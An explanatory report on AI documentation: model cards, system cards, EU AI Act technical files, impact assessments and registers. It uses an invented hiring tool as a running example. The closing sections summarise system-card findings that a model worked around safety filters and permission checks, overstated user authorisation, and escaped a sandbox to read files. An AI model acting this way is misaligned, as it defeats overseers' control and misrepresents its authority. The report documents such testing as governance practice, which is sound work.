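# Model cards, system cards and AI impact assessments: how far documentation has become standard governance practice

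## What the documents are and how to tell whether they are standard practice

AI documentation is the written records organisations keep or publish about the AI systems they build, sell or use. It typically covers what a system is for, what data went into it, how it performed in tests, whom it might harm and where it is used. Machine learning had few shared formats for such records before 2018. Researchers, companies and governments have since proposed dozens, and legislators have written some of them into law.

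The documents that matter most for governance are model cards, system cards, technical documentation, impact assessments and AI inventories. They have different authors and readers, and only some are public.

### The five kinds of document

A model is the trained part of an AI system that turns an input, such as a job application, into an output, such as a score. A model card is a short document that describes a model and its limits. The developer writes it, normally when the model is released, mainly for other developers deciding whether to build on the model. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, lists the usual contents: basic facts about the model, its intended uses and the unintended uses its developer can predict, test results for different groups and conditions, a description of the data, and ethical caveats.

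Few people use a model on its own. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to an engine, which needs a chassis, wheels and steering before anyone can drive it. A finished product also includes filters, interfaces and other software, any of which can change how it behaves. A system card is a longer document that describes a model or product as deployed, including its safety tests, its safeguards and the reasons for releasing it. Companies usually publish it at release. A document's title is an unreliable guide to its contents, however. Meta's 22 system cards explain to ordinary users how products such as Facebook and Instagram rank what they show, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's are long reports on the safety testing of new models. Microsoft publishes similar information under the name "Transparency Notes".

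Technical documentation here means the file that the EU's AI Act requires for certain sensitive systems. According to the European Commission's page on *Article 11*, the company behind the system must write the file before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. Most of the file is not public, and its readers are national authorities and "notified bodies", the outside organisations that assess whether products meet EU rules.

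An impact assessment is a structured study of how an AI system may affect people, normally done before anyone uses the system. The organisation that plans to use the system usually writes the assessment, because the effects depend on where the system is used and on whom. An AI inventory is a list of the AI systems an organisation uses, with a short entry for each. A public inventory is also called a register.

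| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it | When | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Developer of the model | Developers who build on it, users, researchers | At the model's release | Usually |
| System card | Company that releases the model or product | Customers, researchers, regulators | At release, sometimes with later additions | Usually |
| Technical documentation | Company that puts the system on the market | National authorities, notified bodies | Before sale, with updates | Mostly not |
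| Impact assessment | Usually the organisation that will use the system | Its own managers, regulators, sometimes the public | Before use | Varies |
| AI inventory | Organisation that uses the systems, or a government that collects the entries | Oversight bodies, the public | Continuously or at intervals | Varies |

The last column matters because documentation and transparency are different. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) points out that a company may keep complete records without sharing them, and that what it does publish may omit details in its internal records.

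### Where they came from

Impact assessments have the longest history. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a proposed action in a public environmental impact statement before they commit to it. Privacy regulators adopted the same approach, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a data protection impact assessment for high-risk uses of personal data.

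Reisman, Schultz and colleagues' *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018) borrowed from all of these to propose a process for public agencies. It expanded on a short 2018 piece of the same title that the AI Now Institute, a New York research institute, had addressed to a planned city task force two months earlier. Under the full proposal, an agency would publish a list of the automated decision systems it had or wanted, an early version of the AI inventory. It would assess each system for inaccuracy and bias, take public comments, plan access for outside researchers and give people a way to challenge a poor assessment. Data protection assessments fell short on outside scrutiny, since organisations did not share them with the public and no outside researcher reviewed them.

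The proposal applied to every system, however an agency acquired it. Palantir, a data analysis company, had given its platform to the New Orleans police for free, which made it less visible to the city council than a purchase would have been. Reisman and colleagues acknowledged that their precedent, the environmental impact statement, had made agencies more sensitive to environmental values but had not solved environmental degradation. Some governments and companies soon adopted parts of the idea. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* recounts that Canada began to require a checklist version from its agencies, Facebook and Google commissioned human rights assessments, and a 2019 bill in the US Congress would have required assessments from companies with many users.

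The documents on data and models are modelled on a practice in engineering. In electronics, every component comes with a datasheet that gives its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the same for datasets used to train and test models. The dataset's creators would answer questions, worded to discourage yes-or-no answers, about why they made it, how they collected it, whether the people in it consented and what it is suitable for. Gebru and colleagues wanted the creators to fill in the datasheet themselves rather than have software do it, because they hoped the creators would think about the answers while they could still change the dataset.

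Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM based *FactSheets* (2018) on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a manufacturer's written assurance that its product meets a standard. Such declarations are often voluntary and rest on the manufacturer's own tests. Arnold and colleagues wanted one for each AI service as a whole, partly because safe components can add up to an unsafe system. The model card template, which Gebru co-wrote, appeared soon afterwards. By November 2025 the papers on datasheets and model cards had more than 2,000 citations each, according to *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025), and Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, had adopted model cards.

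### One hiring tool and its paperwork

An invented example shows how the documents differ and connect. A software firm, Norvale, sells a tool that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. The tool goes on sale in the EU in January 2028, and its two customers are a chain of furniture shops and a city council. Norvale trained the tool's ranking model on top of a language model from a large AI laboratory.

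Under EU law, Norvale is the provider, and the shops and the council are deployers. The European Commission's page on *Article 3* defines a provider as a party that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. If Norvale used the tool to rank its own job applicants, it would also be a deployer.

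The laboratory's language model is a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform many different tasks and that other firms can build into many products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the model's provider has had to keep its own technical documentation since 2 August 2025. EU-OSHA (2024) lists a separate annex covering what the laboratory must tell firms such as Norvale that build on the model. American state laws use a different term, frontier model, for a model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The EU term depends instead on what a model can do, so one model can easily be both.

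Norvale's tool is also a high-risk system. Under the AI Act, AI is high-risk if it has a listed sensitive use, such as hiring or border control, or is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift. The European Commission's *Employment* page classes tools that rank candidates as high-risk even where recruiters can overrule them, because the ranking is a main input to the decision. A tool that only schedules interviews is not high-risk. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), the duties apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

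The first documents are model cards. The laboratory publishes one for its language model, and Norvale writes another for the ranking model. In its card, Norvale states the intended use (office and shop jobs, applications in English or French), rules out using the model to appraise existing staff, and reports accuracy separately for men and women and for several age groups. Reporting results by group or condition is called disaggregated evaluation.

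Norvale's system card describes how the product handles an application, from upload to ranked list, so it can reveal problems that neither model card would. For example, the ranking model might score people fairly, but if the recruiter's screen shows only the top five, the screen excludes everyone else, however small the difference in score.

The technical documentation contains much of the same information but is written for an authority that has to judge whether the tool is lawful. The European Commission's page on *Annex IV* first lists the tool's purpose, the provider's name, the version and its relation to earlier versions, and the hardware and software it interacts with. Norvale can describe its own work in full, but for the underlying language model it depends on what the laboratory has told it.

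The council has to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before it uses the tool, but the shops do not. The duty applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and certain others such as banks and insurers, according to the European Commission's page on *Recital 96*. The shops may still have to do a data protection assessment under the GDPR. For its assessment, the council needs facts that Norvale does not have, such as who applies for jobs in that city and how a rejected applicant can complain. It also needs Norvale's test results. If the model card reports nothing on applicants with disabilities, the council will have to run its own tests or leave that question open.

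The last document is the inventory, the EU's database of high-risk systems, where Norvale registers the tool. The public can search the database, except for some security-related entries, according to the European Commission's *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database*. The council must also register that it uses the tool. Private deployers don't have to, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. An applicant whom the council turned down could therefore find out from the database that it ranks applicants with Norvale's tool, but one whom the furniture chain turned down could learn only that the tool exists.

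### Five tests of standard practice

A document may be standard in one sense and not in another, so it helps to ask five questions separately.

One test of standard practice is whether law, contract or custom requires anyone to produce the document. These obligations differ in force. NTIA found in March 2024 that many developers had begun to release cards voluntarily, but a company can stop whenever releasing them becomes inconvenient.

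*Coverage* is the share of systems that have the document, and it depends on what one counts. Sidhpurwala and colleagues report that Hugging Face held more than 1.7 million models by mid-2025 and that downloads were heavily concentrated on a few of them, so the share of models with a card may be very different from the share of downloads that come with one. A legal duty does not guarantee coverage either. If Norvale had put its tool on the market in autumn 2027 and left the design unchanged, the high-risk rules would never have applied to the version in the furniture shops, and Norvale and the council would have had until August 2030 to comply for the council's version.

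*Completeness* is whether the document contains what it should. Meta's card for its first LLaMA model broke the training data down by source, with percentages. For LLaMA 2, which also had a card, the company disclosed only that it used a new mix of publicly available data that excluded data from its own products and services. NTIA adds that when every developer chooses its own format, a reader cannot easily tell whether a company is hiding information or does not have it.

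One test of standard practice is whether anyone independent has compared the document with the system. The early templates did not provide for this. Gebru and colleagues stated that a datasheet is not proof of what a dataset contains. Arnold and colleagues did not want suppliers to pick their own measures and test conditions, but they hoped that precise common tests would make outside testing unnecessary. They also described a stricter arrangement in the United States, where manufacturers may vouch for many consumer goods themselves but must have children's products tested by an approved laboratory.

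*Effect.* Does the document change a decision about what to build, release, buy or use? It might influence its readers' decisions, or writing it might lead a developer to fix something. This is the hardest of the five to establish. Winecoff and Bogen reviewed 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 21 empirical studies and found little direct evidence linking documents to better governance. They classed the original papers on datasheets, FactSheets and model cards as feasibility analyses, which show that someone can fill in the template but do not test it with practitioners. The two worked examples in the FactSheets paper describe fictitious services.

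A document can meet the tests of requirement and coverage and fail all the others. Suppose the city council's software contracts all require a model card for every AI tool, and all fourteen suppliers send one. Norvale's card gives a single accuracy figure for all applicants, 91%, and adds that results may vary between groups. A purchasing officer checks that the file opens, then ticks a box. Nobody at the council runs the tool on trial applications, which might have shown that it ranks people over fifty below equally qualified younger ones. The card arrived three weeks after the council signed the contract, and the recruiters who use the rankings have never seen it. Scholars call this symbolic compliance, where an organisation produces the form that a rule requires but carries on as before.

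## Model cards: the template and what published cards contain

Researchers designed the model card to replace the kind of single accuracy figure that Norvale sent to the council. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed that every released model come with a one- to two-page record of what it is for and how well it works for different people. The nine researchers, most of them then at Google, were responding to a pattern of errors discovered only after products were in use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems did not detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that commercial systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women.

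### The nine sections of the template

The template's first section, *model details*, covers who built the model and when, its version and type, and where to send questions. *Intended use* lists the tasks and users the developer had in mind, as well as out-of-scope uses. Mitchell and colleagues took the idea for the latter from warning labels on food and toys.

*Factors* covers whatever might make the model work better or worse, such as the group a person belongs to, the camera lens or the lighting. The developer names the factors that could plausibly matter, then the ones it tested, and explains any difference. The developer of a face detector might explain that skin type matters but that no test set with skin-type labels was available.

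Under *metrics*, the developer explains which error measures it chose. A surveillance system can miss a person it should have detected, or detect one it should not have. Its operators mostly want to avoid misses, while the people under surveillance mostly want to avoid false alarms. Mitchell and colleagues recommended reporting both kinds of error and stating which the developer prioritized.

The template's *evaluation data* section describes the test set. Some of this data should be public so that outsiders can use it too, and it should include people for whom the model may perform poorly. The *training data* section should ideally give the same detail, but less is acceptable because the data may be proprietary. At a minimum, it should outline how different groups are represented.

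*Quantitative analyses* gives the results for each factor and for combinations of factors. *Ethical considerations* covers sensitive data, possible harms and what the developer did to reduce them. A developer that cannot determine the harms should note that it considered them and that they remain unknown. *Caveats and recommendations* covers any remaining concerns, such as groups missing from the test set.

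Mitchell and colleagues filled in the template for two models. One detects smiles in photographs. The other, from Google's sister company Jigsaw, scores how likely readers are to find a comment toxic.

| Section | Smile detector | Toxic-comment classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1 | Jigsaw, 2017, with results for versions 1 and 5 |
| Intended use | Adding cartoon smiles, describing photos to blind people, finding smiling photos; not for detecting emotion | Helping human moderators, giving feedback to commenters; not for fully automated moderation |
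| Factors | Tested: gender and age. Named but not tested: race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting, humidity | Words for sexual orientation, gender identity and race |
| Metrics | Four error rates, with confidence intervals | How well the scores separate toxic from harmless comments, by group |
| Evaluation data | Celebrity photos from CelebA, a public dataset | Artificial sentences with different identity words inserted |
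| Training data | Other photos from CelebA | Proprietary; includes comments from Wikipedia and the *New York Times* |
| Quantitative analyses | By gender, by age and by both together | By identity word and by combinations of words |
| Ethical considerations | The faces belong to public figures | The model ignores a user's history, for privacy |
| Caveats | Only two gender categories; no data on race or skin type | The sentences cover a small set of very specific comments |

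Both cards contain results that a user could act on. When the smile detector labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. It also missed a larger share of real smiles among men than among women. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the model might suit an app that picks out fun moments, where finding smiles matters more than ruling them out, but might not suit a diverse audience.

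Version 1 of Jigsaw's toxicity classifier performed badly on sentences containing "gay", "lesbian" or "homosexual". Some users had noticed this, and Jigsaw had changed its methods by version 5, which treated the groups more evenly. The two versions behaved so differently that a card for one would have misled users of the other. Mitchell and colleagues therefore wanted a new card with each release, and suggested that writing cards routinely might help a team find such problems earlier.

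"Model Cards for Model Reporting", which proposed the template, says that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. It considers it unlikely that cards will soon be standardised enough to prevent misleading ones, and recommends outside audits and adversarial testing as well.

### Disaggregated evaluation

The template's central requirement is to report results by group. Suppose Norvale tests its hiring tool on 1,000 trial applications, 900 from people under fifty and 100 from people over fifty. The tool misjudges 45 of the younger applicants (5%) and 30 of the older ones (30%), so its overall error rate is 7.5%. A buyer who sees only the overall rate would expect it to apply to older applicants too, when their actual rate is four times as high. Because older applicants are only a tenth of the test, the overall rate would rise to just 9.5% even if the tool misjudged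 half of them.

Splitting results by one characteristic at a time can still hide a problem. Mitchell and colleagues cite a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men, so Black women could get neither job. Hiring figures split only by race or only by sex would have looked acceptable. Mitchell and colleagues therefore asked for intersectional results, which combine two or more characteristics.

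The choice of error rate can also hide a difference between groups. Suppose a smile detector is tested on 200 photos of younger people, half of them smiling, and 200 photos of older people, a quarter of them smiling. In both groups it misses 10% of the smiles and wrongly flags 10% of the unsmiling faces. Among the younger people it flags 90 real smiles and 10 false ones, so 10% of its flags are wrong. Among the older people it flags 45 real smiles and 15 false ones, so 25% are wrong. A card that reported only the rates of missed smiles and wrongly flagged faces would show no difference between the groups, but an app that relied on the flags would be wrong more often with older people. This is a reason to report several rates, as the sample card did.

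Error rates are also less certain for small groups. With 30 errors among 100 older applicants, the 95% confidence interval for Norvale's true error rate runs from about 21% to 39%. With 3 errors among 10, it runs from about 7% to 65%, which is too wide to be much use to a buyer. Every further split makes the groups smaller, so intersectional results need much larger test sets. They also need labels for race, gender or age, which many datasets lack and which are sensitive to collect. Mitchell and colleagues preferred self-reported labels, but for their own smile detector they had to use gender and age labels that annotators had guessed from the photos.

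### From template to README file

After Mitchell moved to Hugging Face, the company made the card part of how developers publish a model there. The card is a README.md, the text file in which programmers usually explain a piece of software. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes its format as free text below a metadata header, a short block of labelled entries that software can read. The header can record, for instance, whether the model is adapted from another one. The standard template's sections on bias, risks and limitations are optional, and developers often write little in them.

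The site displays any README file as the model's card, so a page of installation instructions qualifies. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, collected the 1,000 most popular of about 944,000 models, ranked by likes and recent downloads, and found cards for 993. Of the 926 cards in English, only 231 had at least 1,000 words of description, excluding code. A good card can be shorter than that, since the original template aimed for a page or two, but the count suggests that the word "card" covers a wide range of documents.

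### What the surveys found

The largest survey of model cards is no longer current. Liang and colleagues published it in 2024, covering 32,111 cards from Hugging Face. According to *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the survey showed that quality varied a great deal and that sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete. More recent surveys are much smaller.

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer then has little control over what is done with them. Of the 500 models, 498 had a card (99.6%), 425 stated a licence (85%) and 376 had safety-specific fields (75.2%). They found an acceptable use policy, which sets out what users may not do with the model, in 106 (21.2%).

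Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, has a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample. Chae and colleagues left this policy out of the last figure because neither the cards nor the licences mention it. Counting it would have raised the share to about 40%. Their choice is reasonable if the question is what readers can learn from a card, since someone who reads both documents will not learn that the policy exists. The policy may not bind users anyway, because most Qwen models come with the Apache licence, which grants such broad rights to use and modify the model that, in Chae and colleagues' view, it leaves no room for a separate list of forbidden uses.

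Chae and colleagues also tested whether more popular models had deeper documentation, and found that they did not. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related keywords a card contained. The developer's identity mattered more, with many such keywords in cards from Meta and Google and few in those from Qwen. François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* that cards spread through competition, because developers choosing among similar models trusted those with good information and passed over the rest. On this common account, the most-downloaded models should have the fullest cards. Chae and colleagues did not find this, but all 500 models in their sample were already very popular, so their result cannot show whether documentation separates these models from the other two million or so on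 the site.

Keyword counts are a crude measure of depth. Chae and colleagues searched the cards for words from a list of risks by NIST, the US standards agency. Such a search can cover hundreds of cards consistently, and a card with no hits probably has little on safety. A hit is much harder to interpret, because a statement that nobody tested the model for bias contains the same keyword as a table of bias results. The search also found terms related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers in 256 cards, more than half the sample. Some of those cards may report tests for weapons knowledge, but others may only mention chemistry or biology in passing. When Chae and colleagues looked at the text, they found that safety sections often relied on general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model may generate harmful content, without explaining how anyone had tested it or when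 it failed.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used a finer scale on a smaller sample. It rated 100 Hugging Face cards, for models of different types and sizes, on whether each of 11 topics was detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, test metrics and computing requirements. About 65% had something on safety evaluation, and about 60% on bias and on out-of-scope uses, though the safety and bias entries were often superficial. Only about 20% covered interpretability, or how the model's outputs can be explained.

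The two surveys used different methods but reached similar findings. Nearly every popular model has a card, and cards are strongest on the facts a programmer needs to run the model. Developers most often skip or treat briefly the parts that Mitchell and colleagues cared most about, such as the limits of use and the differences between groups. Neither survey compared the cards with the models, so a "detailed" rating means only that the text is specific.

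Cards are also difficult to compare because their section names vary. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names in their sample. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 headings, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and the licence under eight. A buyer who wants to compare models on one point may have to read each card in full.

### Cards that software writes

Language models can help reorganize disordered cards. Toma and colleagues used one to rearrange 48 existing cards into Mitchell and colleagues' template, with two extra sections for practical instructions. The typical card lost 4.5% of its individual pieces of information, and only 1.9% of the sections contained misplaced content. A developer could check and correct the result fairly quickly.

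A more ambitious use is to have software write the card from scratch. NVIDIA, the chip maker, offers a toolkit that takes a model's code, settings and documentation and produces a card in about a minute. It searches the files for passages relevant to each field and gives them to a language model, which drafts the entry. In NVIDIA's own tests, the toolkit filled 91% of the fields, and 76% of the filled fields were correct. Out of 100 fields, roughly 69 would be correct, 22 wrong and 9 blank. Nearly a quarter of the filled fields were wrong even though NVIDIA says the toolkit marks a field as "not found" rather than guess.

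The toolkit depends heavily on existing documentation. When NVIDIA deleted the documentation and left only code and settings, the share of filled fields fell to 61% and accuracy to 28%. The 28% is not strictly comparable with the earlier accuracy figure, because it covers only the fields NVIDIA could verify. In the main test, NVIDIA scored the entries against the source documentation, so a mistake copied from a README would have counted as correct.

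Toma and colleagues got similar results when they generated new cards for their 48 models. They found 26 of the cards (54%) entirely correct, and most of the others had only minor errors, typically in one subsection. Conditions were favourable because the researchers had picked popular models with long, detailed cards. The research paper behind a model was the most useful input. The software was weakest at reproducing sections that call for judgement, such as caveats and recommendations.

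Zhang and colleagues' MetaGAI benchmark covers 2,541 models and datasets. Each language model tested writes a card from the research paper alone, and the researchers compare it with a reference card based on the paper, the code repository and the Hugging Face page. The best performer left out 21% of the fields in the reference model cards. Giving it the repository and the Hugging Face page as well made almost no difference, so missing information was not the main cause. Three other language models gave its writing an average score of 4.55 out of 5. Other software wrote the reference cards, although two human annotators rated a sample of 100, so the benchmark partly measures how well one set of models agrees with another.

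Across all the systems that Zhang and colleagues tested, completeness was above 70% for basic model details and below 50% for ethical considerations. The papers often contain little about ethics, so a language model has little to extract. When the three models that drafted the reference cards agreed closely on ethical considerations, it was mostly because all three lacked evidence. Zhang and colleagues advise treating generated cards as drafts for a person to review.

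Automatic generation could still be useful. Volunteers and small teams publish many of the models on Hugging Face, and a rough card that leaves unknown fields blank is better than none. The blanks also show a team what it has failed to document. But software that reads a repository cannot supply results for tests nobody ran, and test results broken down by group are the hardest part of the template to produce.

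Automatic generation also lets developers publish a card without having thought about the model. That is why Gebru and colleagues wanted people rather than software to fill in datasheets. Mitchell and colleagues' template also requires thought, because developers are supposed to note harms they considered but could not determine. Software can write that note when nobody has considered any harms. A reader of a hand-written card could at least infer that someone had spent some time on the question. If automatic generation becomes routine, a figure like 99.6% will be even weaker evidence of how carefully developers work.

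Checking may also become automatic. Mamirov and colleagues built a system in which three language models vote on how complete a model's documentation is, and used it to score 50 models for less than $3 in total. They acknowledge that companies might write their documentation to score well. A company could have one language model write its card and another grade it, without anyone reading either.

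### A card with error rates users can act on

A card that OpenAI (2026) released on 16 November still follows the original idea. It describes a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, for detecting child sexual abuse material. Platforms already recognise known images by comparing digital fingerprints. The classifier estimates whether an uncatalogued image shows abuse, so that human reviewers can look at the most likely cases first. The card has sections on training data, performance by demographic group, tests with partner organisations, intended uses and known limitations.

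The most important numbers are the results by race. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. A single average would have hidden this gap, as it hides the results for older applicants in Norvale's test.

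Other results can help a platform decide how many reviewers it needs. In tests on images from live services, reviewers confirmed 72% of the flagged images as new abuse material, according to El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil*. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that OpenAI estimates the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. A platform should expect a lower share of correct flags if abuse images are rarer among its uploads than in the tests. It can also respond to the racial gap, for example by sending lower-scoring images to human reviewers and accepting more false alarms.

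Mitchell is one of Rodriguez's four co-authors on the article that welcomed the card. In April 2026 she and François had complained that child safety tools had no such documentation. Fewer than five commercial classifiers existed for new abuse images, and platforms had few alternatives if a vendor disclosed nothing. An engineer often could not find out whether a tool had been trained on confirmed abuse images or merely combined a nudity detector with an age estimator. The two methods fail in different ways. For example, a tool that estimates age may miss an image in which the child's face is not visible.

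Companies also had a reason not to publish failure rates, since doing so invites criticism and perhaps lawsuits. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that hiding the risk does not remove it, and that OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the gap but should now investigate the cause and show improvement. They add that nobody can tell whether rival tools do better, because the companies that make them publish no cards. They also criticise the use of US racial categories, which do not measure how people look.

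The original template calls for test data that outsiders can use, which OpenAI cannot offer for this test. The test images came from past child abuse cases, through the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American organisation that receives reports of abuse. Possessing such images is a crime in most countries, so few other organisations could lawfully repeat the test.

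## System cards: what AI companies publish when they release a model

OpenAI's card for its child-safety classifier describes a model with one narrow task. AI companies publish much longer system cards for the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. In these cards, they mainly explain why they considered the model safe enough to release.

### From Instagram's feed to book-length reports

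In February 2022, Meta published one of the first system cards, about Instagram's feed. That April, OpenAI drew on both model cards and system cards for a document about its image generator DALL·E 2, which only a limited group of testers could then use. The document covered the filters, the stereotypes in the generated images and the findings of outside testers.

The GPT-4 system card of March 2023 set the pattern for later ones. More than 50 outside experts had probed the model for dangerous behaviour, and OpenAI compared an early version's answers with those of the launched version. The card also dealt with questions that Mitchell and colleagues had not planned for, such as whether the model could help someone build a weapon, or could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. OpenAI left the model's size, architecture, training data and computing power out of the accompanying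 technical report, citing competition and safety.

Later cards cover safety at greater length but still give little detail about how companies build their models. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has 319 pages (Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). Yet *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article on the same release, lists the parameter count (a measure of size), architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

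Companies published these cards voluntarily, and in 2025 three of them released major models without one. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users on 25 March and published a card about three weeks later, saying the earlier release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April and said it would not write a system card because the model was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced. xAI released Grok 4 in July. Its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI published no results until it released a short card in late August.

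Google's explanation is weak, because a model that the public can use exposes people to the same risks whatever the company calls the release. OpenAI had a better argument. If GPT-4.1 could do nothing that earlier models could not, it added little danger, but without a card readers could not check whether that was so. Anthropic now makes a similar argument inside its cards. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 begins its discussion of severe risks by noting that the model is less capable overall than Fable 5, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 makes the same comparison with the company's larger models. Readers can check this argument against the test results in the cards and disagree. California and other states have since required the largest developers to publish such documentation when they release a model.

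### One card, part by part

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September and runs to about 210 pages. The two names refer to one model with two levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, whose filters block certain requests about biology and cybersecurity. Vetted organisations can apply for Mythos, which has looser filters.

| Part | Pages | What it covers | Version tested |
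|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risks | 31 | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, loss of control | Final Mythos 5.1 for some tests, an earlier version without safeguards for others |
| Cybersecurity | 14 | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws; strength of the filters | Mythos 5.1 for skill, Fable 5.1 for the filters |
| Harmful requests | 18 | Child safety, self-harm, political bias | Mythos 5.1, in some tests with the instructions used on claude.ai |
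| Agents | 13 | Malicious use of agents; hidden instructions planted in web pages or files | Mythos 5.1; a version without safeguards for influence campaigns |
| Alignment | 49 | Deception, rule-breaking, evasion of oversight | Mythos 5.1 |
| Model welfare | 27 | Whether the model may have interests of its own, and how it describes its situation | Mythos 5.1 |
| Capabilities | 40 | Coding, science, office work, languages | Both |

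Anthropic describes the training data in less than a page, calling it a proprietary mix of public web content, public and private datasets, and material generated by other models.

The last column of the table matters because a result applies only to the version that produced it. During training, Anthropic saves successive copies of the model, called snapshots, and it also makes a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Testers often use the helpful-only version to measure dangerous knowledge, since a finished model may refuse a question it could answer. Anthropic is not fully consistent about which version it used. At the start of its summary of severe risks, it states that all the evaluations in the section used the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1, but two pages later it explains that several biological risk scores come from an earlier helpful-only snapshot.

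#### Dangerous capabilities

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known kind of weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new one.

On two long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the 0.80 threshold that Anthropic had set for a notable result. On a test of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. It did badly on a task about evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, fully meeting the criteria for one pathogen out of ten. The automatic grader for this task can pass designs that would not work and fail some that might, so Anthropic doubts that the test measures anything useful and plans to drop it. Based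 on the evidence as a whole, the company treats the model as having reached CB-1 and applies the matching safeguards.

CB-2 depended more on human judgement. Specialists worked with the model on weapons scenarios and rated its help from 0 (no better than a textbook) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. In a separate exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The two teams that included specialists in plant disease scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure.

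Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, even though it agreed that the generalists had largely closed the gap, which could suggest that the model replaces expertise. It cited the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. It still applied the stricter biology safeguards, as it had with Mythos 5.

No single score in the card determines whether the model is placed below CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who reviews most major system cards at length, raises this problem in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, about the next version of the model. Anthropic again reported somewhat higher results and again placed the model below CB-2. Mowshowitz thinks the decision was right but asks what result would have changed it. If a company doesn't answer that question in advance, it can judge each improvement too small to matter, even if the improvements add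 up.

#### Misuse and safeguards

The misuse tests measure how the model responds to harmful requests and how well the filters stop them. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. The written instructions that Anthropic adds on claude.ai made the model safer there than on its own.

In one test, the helpful-only version ran simulated influence campaigns and scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its higher threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because models now score near the top of the test and the people they try to persuade are simulated. Both points are reasonable, but they also apply to low scores on simulated tests, which developers are less likely to discount.

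When Fable 5.2's filters block a request on cybersecurity or biology, an older Claude model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A benchmark score for Mythos therefore does not describe what a Fable user gets on those subjects. In early use, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1.

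#### Alignment

Alignment tests check for harmful behaviour that no user asked for. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task, but more likely to make statements that contradicted information it had when it was instructed to and the harm seemed low.

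Some of the evidence came from monitoring real use inside the company, which caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a flaw in a sandbox, a closed test environment, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

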